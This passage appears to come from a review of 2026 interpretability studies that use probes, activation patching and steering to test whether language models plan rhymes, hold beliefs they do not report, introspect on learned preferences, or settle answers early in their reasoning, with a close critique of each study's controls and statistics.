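Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the last word of the first line and the line break after it separately. In the largest model from each of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, but only Gemma-3-27B used this information to write the next line. When Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the line break with one from a prompt that called for a different rhyme, up to 63% of Gemma's new lines followed the replacement's rhyme, although this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and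 Llama-3.1-70B, where the rhyme continued to depend on the last word of the first line.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the line-break result in four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In one model, adding a rhyme word's feature at the line break made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 attempts, but it did not redirect the rhyme at the end of the line. Jacopin chose features that directly promote rhyme words, and so might have missed features that represent a plan.

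A further test on Gemma 2 2B avoided that problem by replacing the whole activation at the line break with one from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with four without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance. Jacopin thinks these results limit where the finding applies rather than refute it, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger. Size alone cannot explain the difference, though, because Ma and Rui found the effect in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model but not in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

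## Comparing internal beliefs with what a model says when asked

A researcher can also ask a model what it has concluded and compare the reply with the model's activations and choices. This method is the closest parallel to Maia and McClelland's questionnaire, and in both cases a poor answer may only mean that the question was badly designed.

### Three games with hidden information

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B play three kinds of game:

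- Matrix games: two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives the points for each combination. The model sees the table and up to 30 earlier rounds, but not the fixed probabilities with which its opponent chooses A or B.
- A version of Kuhn poker: three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds without seeing each other's cards.
- The Chameleon: four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is the secret one, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

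Sobotka and colleagues measured what the model had inferred in two ways. First, they applied a linear probe to the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move. They trained these probes to predict the truth about the game, unlike probes that predict a model's own answer. Second, they added a question to the same prompt, such as which card Player 0 most likely held, and told the model to reply with only the answer. They call a probe's output an "internal belief", but they mean only that the information is decodable.

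The probes were more accurate than the replies on four of the five hidden facts: the opponent's probabilities, an opponent's poker card, the chameleon's identity, and the matrix game's Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone). Some replies barely beat a baseline that always gave the most common answer in the training data, and the replies about the equilibrium did worse than the baseline. The replies were more accurate than the probes on the fifth fact, the secret word in The Chameleon.

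The probes had limits too. In one test, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, and the model had to infer which one it faced. When each type had one pair of probabilities, probe accuracy for the larger models was above 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type behaved differently in red and blue rounds. A nonlinear probe declined in the same way, so the information was probably missing and not just hard for a linear probe to detect.

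The internal beliefs also responded less and less to new evidence. If one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%, seeing an A should multiply the odds on the second type by 0.63 / 0.28, or 2.25. Early in a game, the probe's odds followed this rule fairly well, and better than the odds in the replies did. By round 10, the correlation between the probe's shifts and the correct ones fell to less than half its initial value.

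A probe might also do the inferring itself. The prompt lists the opponent's past moves, so a probe that could recover those moves could estimate the opponent's probabilities by counting them. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by training a linear predictor directly on the payoffs, the past moves and the round number. It estimated the probabilities almost as well as the probe did, so the probe's success on them is little evidence that the model had inferred them. The predictor did no better than chance on the equilibrium and the opponent's type, while the probe did much better.

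The team concludes that the model itself had computed these two facts. That is plausible, but no linear predictor could have computed them from the raw numbers, regardless of training. An activation contains thousands of nonlinear combinations of the input, and a probe can use those even if none of them represents the equilibrium. A nonlinear predictor trained on the raw information would have been a stricter control.

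### What labels give a probe

The team trained the probes on about 2,600 labeled matrix games, 1,300 poker hands and 760 rounds of The Chameleon, and used additional games to choose the best layer and training settings. They asked the model only one question and gave it no examples.

Labels teach a probe what to expect before it has any evidence. In the matrix games, the opponent's probability of playing A was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Suppose the opponent has played A in both of the first two rounds. The team's question asks for the opponent's "most likely" policy, and the literally correct reply is 100% A. But after *k* plays of A in *n* rounds, the average of the true probabilities is

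(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

which here is 3/4. A probe trained on many such games will learn to answer about 75%. Over all the games that begin this way, a reply of 100% misses the true probability by 25 percentage points on average, and a reply of 75% by about 16. The probe scores better although it has no more information about this opponent. The advantage shrinks as the rounds accumulate.

The model's replies did better than the internal measure only for the secret word. Sobotka and colleagues judged an ordinary linear probe unsuitable there, and instead compared the activation with the model's stored vectors for the 16 words, much as the logit lens does. They attribute the result to this weaker method, and they may be right, since such a comparison can fail at middle layers. But this was also the only case in which the internal measure was not trained on labels, which may explain the result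 too.

The team checked how much the probes relied on their training. They calculated how many bits it would take to send the opponent's type in each game to a receiver who already had the activations and had to train a probe along the way. The message gets longer with each example the probe needs before it becomes useful. Llama's activations still shortened the message by a factor of 1.85. The probe therefore found real information with fairly little training, but the team did not run the same test on the model's replies.

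Whether the comparison is fair depends on the claim. To show that activations contain a fact, a researcher may use as many labels as necessary, because a probe can't be trained to find the fact without them. To show that a model fails to report what it has inferred, the researcher should give the verbal measure the same help. One simple way would be to use the same 2,600 games to train a small correction on the model's replies, which could learn to change a reply of 100% to 75%. Another would be to include some solved games in the prompt. Training the model itself to answer would help more, but it might teach the model to make new inferences. Critics of Maia and McClelland raised the same worry about the questionnaire.

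Verbal questions might also work better if the model can reason before it replies. Sobotka and colleagues asked them of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, and their stated beliefs were much more accurate in almost every game. Both models identified the opponent's type better when there were red and blue rounds, apparently because they could use the extra evidence. GPT-5.4 mini, which replied without reasoning, did worse with the extra rounds, as the open-weight models had. Requiring an instant reply may therefore explain much of the verbal measure's weakness. But as with forced answers, the model may have worked out its reply only after it was asked.

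### From beliefs to good moves

The team used steering to test whether the internal beliefs affected the models' moves. In matrix games, pushing an activation along the probe's direction moved play in about 70% of trials (compared with 50% by chance) towards what the model would do against the kind of opponent that direction represents. The result was close to chance for GPT-OSS in poker and for the secret word in The Chameleon.

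They also calculated how many points a player would earn by always making the best move against the opponent that the probe described. Llama's own play covered 34.4% of the distance between random and perfect play. Following the probe would have covered 96.2% of the remaining distance, bringing the total to about 97.5%. The model's verbal replies were less accurate than the probe, but acting on them would also have led to much better moves and more points than its actual play.

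Many of the bad moves that Sobotka and colleagues describe as a gap between belief and action may have had nothing to do with beliefs about the opponent. In one of their example prompts, B earns 9.6 points instead of 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent plays B, so B is better whatever the opponent does. With random payoffs, half of all such games have an action like this. A model that chooses wrongly in one of them has failed to compare the payoffs, and a probe can point to the right move even if the belief it reads is inaccurate.

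The team found another cause that does not involve beliefs. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best move, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best move. Llama still favored the letter A after the team swapped the order of the two actions. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the model's moves considerably, but did not reliably raise its score. Isolating the effect of unused beliefs would require looking only at games in which the best move depends on the opponent.

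The gap may also be narrowing in simple games. If GPT-5.4 mini had acted on its stated beliefs, it would have earned more points in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) used a one-billion-parameter model to imitate the card game's brain-damaged patients, some of whom chose badly despite knowing better. The model had to choose between two described paths. It took the good path in 52% of 40 runs when the prompt described past experiences, and in 80% of 40 runs when Glover also added an emotion vector to its activations. With so few runs, the true improvement could be anywhere from about 8 to 47 percentage points. Glover chose the vector's strength by trying several on the same task, and at the chosen strength about half of the responses went off topic. Glover never asked the model what it knew, so the experiment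 cannot show whether the model knew more than it would report.

### Choices that a model cannot yet describe

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, did not need a trained probe to find out what their model had learned, because they could infer it from the model's choices. They invented 100 fictitious characters with preferences about particular objects, such as Gregor Samsa choosing washing machines or Prometheus choosing hotels. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes. The team trained Qwen3-32B to choose the option with the higher score:

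score = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + p₅z₅

Here p is the weight of an attribute and z is the option's position in that attribute's range, from 0 to 1. Suppose there are only two attributes, and Prometheus gives room size a weight of 100 and noise a weight of −50. A hotel at 0.6 for size and 0.8 for noise scores 60 − 40 = 20. One at 0.3 for size and 0.1 for noise scores 30 − 5 = 25, so Prometheus prefers the quieter hotel with smaller rooms. The training examples contained only such choices, not the weights.

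The team used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind 16 of the model's choices for each character. In separate conversations, they asked it 24 times how heavily it had weighted each attribute and averaged the replies. They measured decision performance as the correlation between the estimated weights and the invented ones, and faithfulness as the correlation between the estimated weights and the reported ones. A model that learned the wrong weights but reported them accurately would therefore still count as faithful.

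After 1,000 training steps, decision performance was 0.82 but faithfulness was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps they were 0.92 and 0.83, although the team had never trained the model to report anything. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to describe their choices, and two gave reports that were negatively correlated with what they did. The delay in faithfulness may not be general, since in Gemma 4 models faithfulness either rose together with decision performance or stayed low.

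The model at 1,000 steps may have been able to report more than the question revealed. To answer, it had to give five numbers at once about a decision it had not made in that conversation. Whether Prometheus likes quiet hotels would have been an easier question. The comparison was also uneven because the model had by then trained on roughly 320 choices per character and on no reports.

Atkinson and colleagues did try a more sensitive method, letting the same checkpoints reason before responding. Faithfulness then stayed comparatively high throughout, without the early collapse. This suggests that better questioning could have drawn out the missing knowledge, but the result comes from a single run, and the model reasoned before making its choices as well as before reporting on them. Even before training, Qwen3-32B's reports matched its choices moderately well, probably because common sense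 guided both. Reasoning may have kept both close to common sense for longer.

### What changed inside the model

The team trained the model through adapters, which are small sets of weights added to its layers. They removed the adapters one layer at a time and found that the faithful checkpoint depended on layers five or six places earlier than the unfaithful one did. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to put it into words.

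They tested this on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and had not learned to report its preferences. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports markedly more accurate than training all 40. When they trained only later layers, the reports never became comparably accurate. Since the team controlled where the model could store what it learned, this is good evidence that the storage location affects how accurate the reports become.

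Next they trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character. One adapter in each pair was added to the unfaithful checkpoint and the other to the faithful one. For every part of an adapter, the team estimated its contribution to the choices and to the reports, then computed the cosine similarity between the two patterns. The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. The contribution to reports peaked at layer 38 in both kinds of model. The contribution to choices also peaked at layer 38 in the faithful models, but at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

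The faithful models' choices and reports seem to come from a single store of information, one of the possibilities that Maia and McClelland listed for their players. But every faithful adapter was applied to the later checkpoint, whose extra 2,000 steps of training could have made the patterns more similar for some other reason. Across the 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint, Atkinson and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.20 between similarity and faithfulness. The two groups' scores also overlap, so a low score does not show that a particular report is false.

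### Correct answers after failed reasoning

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) looked for knowledge that a model's reasoning had failed to bring out. They gave two models 1,319 arithmetic word problems twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once for only the final number. They then copied a single activation from the reasoning run into the last prompt token of the answer-only run, at the same layer, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning and about half the layers.

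Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one copied activation led to the correct answer, including nearly all of those the model got wrong with reasoning. But a typical problem allowed nearly 3,000 attempts, so even if each had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding by luck, about 95% of problems would have had at least one success. The share of attempts that succeeded is more informative. For problems on which the reasoning had failed, it averaged 12.6%, with a median of 8.1%.

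Many of the successes came from new reasoning. In one problem, Imma feeds three cats 60 grams each, twice a day, and the question is how long 720 grams will last. The model's original reasoning left out the number of cats and arrived at six days. After the team copied in the activation from the word "need", the model reworked the problem with three cats, despite being told to give only a number, and got the correct answer of two days.

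Llama answered correctly 62.5% of the time when a copied activation made it write out full reasoning, but 10.8% of the time when it gave only an answer, barely above its 8.7% without help. Activations from the first quarter of the reasoning, before most of the calculation, worked best. The copied activation therefore seems mostly to have started a new attempt and seldom to have supplied a finished answer.

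Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced activations that had worked with random vectors of the same length, and only 20.7% still led to the correct answer. The content of the activations clearly mattered, but it may have been closer to "work through this step by step" than to the solution. Copying activations from the reasoning about a different problem would help distinguish these two possibilities. The direct prompt also forbade the model to show any steps, so the team could easily have asked a better question by having the model reason through each failed problem many more times and counting how often it succeeded.

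In a follow-up study, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) built a separate direction for each test question, using that question's label. They sorted the activations from the question's reasoning by whether copying them produced the correct answer, combined the two groups into that direction, and turned the last prompt activation towards it. Across 25 tasks, Llama's accuracy when asked for a direct answer rose from 46% to 85%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 52% to 86%.

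However, they had to know the correct answer to each question before they could build its direction. If the answer is "yes", the method selects activations that make the model say "yes", so it could succeed even if the model didn't know the answer. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, the improvement disappeared, leaving accuracy at 46% and 50%. Sobotka and colleagues' probes passed a harder test, because they had to predict hidden facts in games that weren't used to train them.

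## Testing whether a probe reads a decision or the next word

Suppose a model is working out which of five people owns a dog, and it is about to write "it could be Ben". For the model to produce that name, the activation at the token before it must already encode "Ben". A probe that outputs "Ben" there may have detected the model's conclusion or just its next word. If Ben turns out to be the final answer, both explanations fit the probe's output.

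Han and colleagues tested whether a probe reads the model's decision or its next word by looking at moments when the model was about to name a candidate other than its final answer. Confusing the two is mainly a problem for probes placed inside the reasoning, such as those Boppana and colleagues used to predict final answers long before a text monitor could. At the end of a prompt, the next word is rarely a candidate answer, and a probe there is more likely to be reading the question itself.

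### Two probes at the same token

In Han and colleagues' main task, DecisionDepth, a model follows a short chain of rules to find which of several candidates is correct. Each candidate appears once in the description, in the same role and at a random place, so the model can't identify the answer from superficial cues. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of 1,040 problems when it wrote out its reasoning.

The team first trained a probe on the final answer alone. Its accuracy was 18%, which is chance, sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that exact answers appear only near the end of a calculation. Two tokens after the answer, accuracy had fallen back to 39%. A decision should still be detectable just after the model writes it down, so the probe was probably detecting the upcoming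 word, although the model may also have kept the answer at an earlier token.

To separate the two signals, the team took correct responses in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one. They recorded the activation just before the first wrong candidate and trained two probes of the same design on it. One predicted the candidate the model was about to name, and the other predicted the final answer.

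The two probes have different chance levels. With *K* candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/*K* of the time. The next mention is never the correct candidate at these positions, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the correct one would be right 1/(*K* − 1) of the time. Han and colleagues subtract the appropriate level from each accuracy and call the difference the emission gap:

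gap = [accuracy(next mention) − average of 1/(*K* − 1)] − [accuracy(final answer) − average of 1/*K*]

For Qwen3.5-4B this gives

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697

They obtained similar results with Llama 3.1 8B and on a public set of logic puzzles called Logical Deduction. Chance levels are in brackets.

| Model and task | Responses | Next mention | Final answer | Reported gap |
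|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

(The team trained each probe three times and took medians, so the columns don't always combine exactly. The Logical Deduction row also includes positions after the model had named the correct answer, because too few responses met the stricter rule.)

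The final answer scored 0.035 above chance on DecisionDepth, and this excess may be real. Han and colleagues counted a signal as present only if it was at least three standard errors above chance. With 353 responses, the standard error is √(0.186 × 0.814 / 353), or about 0.021, so the excess is only 1.7 standard errors. The same excess would have passed with about 1,100 responses. When they included the first wrong candidate named anywhere in the reasoning, they had 883 responses and the final answer passed, scoring 0.232 against a chance level of 0.187. However, some of those positions came after the model had already written the correct answer.

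### What the probe could have missed

A low score for the final answer could mean that the probe was too insensitive to find it. Han and colleagues tested this by adding the vector that represents the correct candidate to each activation, at several strengths, and retraining the probe. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 0.975 at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth and 0.249 at about a thirtieth, all above the 0.221 without the added vector. In Llama, accuracy without it fell between the results for a thirtieth and a tenth. So if these models represented the final answer in the same way as the added vector, the signal must have been very faint. But a model may represent its answer along some other direction, and the probe's sensitivity to the added vector is only weak evidence that it would detect that.

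The team also tried larger probes, up to one with 6.3 million parameters. As the probes grew, their accuracy rose from 30% to 96% on the training problems but stayed between 16% and 19% on new problems, where chance was about 18%, so the larger probes were memorizing the training problems. The probes used activations from before the reasoning, so the test doesn't show whether a larger probe would have found the final answer just before a mention.

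A more basic difficulty is that Llama had probably not worked out the final answer on DecisionDepth by the time it named its first wrong candidate, since it scored at chance when it had to answer without reasoning. If so, the large emission gap shows that activations carry the next word when the model has not yet reached an answer, but not that a probe would confuse the next word with the final answer when the model has reached one.

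Logical Deduction is a better test, because Qwen3.5-4B solved 58% of those puzzles without reasoning, against 17% by chance, so it could often have had an answer early. The probe did not detect one. But it also missed the planted signal at a tenth of full strength on this task, scoring 0.177 against a chance level of 0.173. The probe may therefore have been too weak to detect an early answer on the task where one was most likely.

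### The opposite result on exam questions

Han and colleagues then ran the comparison on a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, with rules they had fixed before generating the data. The model answered four-option MMLU questions with its separate reasoning turned on. This time they used an attention probe that could draw on the whole response so far, as Boppana and colleagues had. They tested it at every point in the reasoning where the model would refer to an option letter within the next 64 tokens and that letter was not its final answer.

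Here the final answer was much easier to decode than the next mention. At one layer, the probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next mention beat it by 23. The difference was almost the same at a deeper layer and hardly varied between training runs.

Part of this difference arises because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next letter mentioned keeps changing, which makes the final answer easier to predict. Even with the best single letter for each question known in advance, always guessing that letter would predict the next mention only 58% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting the difference as a difference in how much information the activations contain.

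There is, however, good evidence that the final-answer probe wasn't just reading a nearby letter. At positions before the model had referred to any option letter, the probe still beat the baseline by 40 points. Predicting the most recently mentioned letter would have beaten the baseline by only about 18 points over all positions.

On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe's output matched the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. So in Qwen3-8B, the probe followed the model's choice rather than the correct option. Boppana and colleagues' results had largely left open which of the two a probe follows.

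Neither check fully establishes an early decision. In the wrongly answered questions, many of the positions came after the model had written its answer, when a probe could easily pick it up. A stricter test would use only wrongly answered questions and only positions before the first option letter. Even there, the model might already have written "this must be the mitochondria" without naming option C, and the probe could be reading that conclusion from the text. Han and colleagues had to abandon the same experiment on Llama 3.1 8B because that model listed the options from A to D and then stated its conclusion without the letter.

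### Attempts to find early answers in smaller models

Before testing Qwen3-8B, Han and colleagues tried to reproduce the finding that answers can be decoded early, using a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and, again, multiple-choice exam questions. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their probe predicted the final letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. At the end of the reasoning, it was right 91.5% of the time.

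This is weak evidence against the original result. The probe could use only the most recent 64 tokens, so it could not draw on the prompt or the start of the reasoning, where an early answer would most likely be. Boppana and colleagues had also found that answers become available later in smaller models. A third of the responses did not reach an answer within the limit of 4,096 tokens, so the team left them out.

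In this model, too, the next mention was easier to decode than the final answer just before the model first named another option (79.4% against 30.3%). But the team drew no conclusion about this model because a control failed. When they shuffled the labels for the next mention, a probe should have been guessing among three letters and been right about a third of the time, but it was right 42.6% of the time. Models tend to discuss options in order, so a probe can partly predict the next letter without reading anything specific to the response.

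### Why the order reversed

Han and colleagues changed the model, task, tested positions, probe and reasoning mode between DecisionDepth and the exam questions. Any of these changes could have reversed the result. They tried to narrow down the cause by testing Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both tasks with the same attention probe.

On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next mention did not train reliably in either model, so that half of the comparison has no valid results. In Qwen3-8B, their final training loss was between 1.80 and 1.91, compared with about 1.79 for random guessing. The information may still have been present, since a much smaller probe had predicted the next mention in Qwen3.5-4B almost perfectly, though with separate reasoning turned off and at more carefully chosen positions. Whether a probe trains successfully is not evidence of whether the model has decided.

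On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B gave the same result as Qwen3-8B at the more reliable of the two layers tested, with the final answer easier to decode. On the 415 questions that both models contributed, the effect was almost the same size. Han and colleagues treat this as exploratory because they changed one of their rules after some probes had failed a training check. If the result holds, the choice of model cannot fully explain which order appears, since Qwen3.5-4B produced both.

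The task seems the most likely cause. Many exam questions require only recall, so a model can have an answer before it discusses the options, while it has to work through the DecisionDepth rules. But the probe, the positions and the reasoning mode changed along with the task, and no experiment has yet varied them one at a time.

### Changing the next word without changing the answer

Han and colleagues also tested whether the signals they decoded have any influence. They steered Qwen3.5-4B in the direction that would most increase the probe's score for a different candidate. As a check, they steered it just before it wrote its answer, when a working method should change the output. The steering changed none of 400 answers, so they concluded that the experiment was not evidence for or against influence.

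They then tried swapping activations. When the model was about to name candidate B, they replaced the activation at one layer with the one from just before it named another candidate, C, elsewhere in the same response. Four controls show what the swap depends on:

| Replacement activation | Model names C next | Model names B next |
|---|---|---|
| From just before a mention of C | 70.0% | 27.7% |
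| From a random position | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| From just before another mention of B | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Original activation plus noise of matching size | 0.3% | 99.0% |
| None | 0.0% | 99.8% |

The swap therefore transferred the identity of the next candidate. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to expected, because the activation just before a name must contain whatever the later layers need to produce it.

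The final answer changed in 0.5% of the 397 responses with a swap and in 0.3% without one, so the model nearly always reached its original answer even after naming the wrong candidate along the way. The next word and the final answer can therefore differ under intervention, as well as in what a probe decodes. However, the swap affected a single token, and the model could still reread the problem and the rest of its reasoning. The team had not decided beforehand how small an effect would count as none. The experiment also does not show that the model already had a final answer at the time of the swap, since it may have worked one out afterwards.

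### Control tasks

Well before researchers used probes to look for decisions, they were debating what a successful probe shows. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe finds information already in the activations or learns the task on its own. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

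For comparison, they made up a control task by assigning every word in the vocabulary a random label. "Love", for instance, might always get label 17, whatever the sentence. Nothing in ELMo's training could have taught it these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing the word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

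A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, a selectivity of 4.5. Its high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best, since ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity.

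In Hewitt and Liang's control, unlike Boppana and colleagues', each word keeps the same random label, so a probe that memorizes the labels can succeed on new sentences. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the control too artificial, because the best strategy is pure memorization, which isn't true of real language tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative, the message-length measure that Sobotka and colleagues used for their games.

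Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted the idea to chains of thought. Their probe predicted whether copying an activation from the reasoning into a direct prompt would produce the correct answer. Copying works more often from early positions, so a probe might succeed by detecting how far along the reasoning is. To control for this, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUC of 0.84, while control probes given the shuffled labels averaged 0.55, so position explained little of the result. Researchers who probe for a final answer could use the same control.

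Tests for memorization would not have exposed the problem that concerns Han and colleagues, because the activations do encode the next word and a probe that reads it will pass any such test. Finding out whether a probe reads the decision or the next word requires testing it at positions where the two differ.

### Why a good probe can be a poor steering direction

Even a probe that reads the right signal may not give the best direction for changing it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first rises when the model is going to answer "yes", but it also rises with the length of the question. The second depends only on length. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the effect of length, so its direction is (1, −1). But "yes" and "no" activations differ on average only in the first number, so the direction from "no" to "yes" is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's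 direction would also change the model's record of the question's length.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this in three models by comparing a range of directions between these two extremes. They adjusted the strength of each push so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer than the best probe to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that their probes' weights typically pointed more than 70 degrees away from the direction along which the two groups of activations differed.

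Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. steered with a difference of means, which this evidence suggests was a good choice. Han et al. derived their steering direction from a trained probe, which may help explain why steering with it failed.

Another reason for failure is that some outputs are hard to promote at a given moment. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that the effect of a small push on a concept is approximately a product of three factors:

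effect ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the model's output at all. Responsiveness is how readily the concept's words can gain probability in the current context, and alignment is how well the push favors those words over others. If the concept's words have a total probability of *p*, responsiveness is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 when *p* is one half but about 0.03 when *p* is one in a thousand, so the same push has roughly a sixteenth of the effect. A model that has just finished its reasoning probably gives the other candidates almost no probability, which would make Han and colleagues' check hard to pass.

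Across 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Each model's output was sensitive to only a few dozen directions at a time, about 1% of those available, and these varied with the context. When Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to the sensitive directions, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while the probes' accuracy fell by only 3%. Steering can therefore fail because the researcher chose a poor direction or moment, even if the model uses the information.

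### A decodable signal that did not help

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) searched for a useful direction more thoroughly than would be practical in a large model. They trained a model with three million parameters on ChainSearch, a puzzle in which the model combines six given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model writes out each step and writes "BACK" whenever it abandons an attempt. It solved 71% of the puzzles.

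Nwadike and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the final answer would be correct and whether the target could still be reached from the current numbers. The probes for correctness did better than chance early in the reasoning, and their AUC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The labels for whether the target could still be reached may contain errors. In the paper's example, the target is 425 and the model has turned 6 and 75 into 450, leaving 3, 10, 10 and 50. They call this a dead end, but 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) is 425.

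They then steered the model with the probes' weights, the difference of means, and vectors optimized directly to make correct answers more likely, varying the layer, component, token and strength. Nothing helped consistently. In one of the better results, steering with the difference of means corrected five of 256 answers and made four others wrong. With so few puzzles, the test would have missed a gain of one or two percentage points, but a gain of more than about three is unlikely in that setting. They also chose steering strengths using only 16 puzzles per setting, so they may have missed better ones.

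Steering changed how long the responses were and how often the model backtracked, so the directions had some influence, but they did not make the model better at the puzzle.

That is not very surprising, because whether a model is on the right track is a judgment about its reasoning, and making it represent "this is going well" does not determine which numbers it should multiply. Steering in one direction can specify the whole outcome when the outcome is a yes-or-no answer or a choice to call a tool. ChainSearch is therefore a reason not to infer influence from a high AUC, but it doesn't contradict the experiments in which steering changed an answer. The same reasoning may explain why Mehrafarin and Konstas's directions stopped working when averaged over a task.

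In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) report an even wider gap between what a probe can decode and what a model does. On a bracket-matching task, their probe decoded the number of open brackets with 82% accuracy, but the model, Gemma 2 9B, got none of the answers right. They conclude that the model represents the relevant structure without using it. However, the task uses several types of bracket, and the number still open does not determine which type must close next, so the model may have lacked other information it needed.
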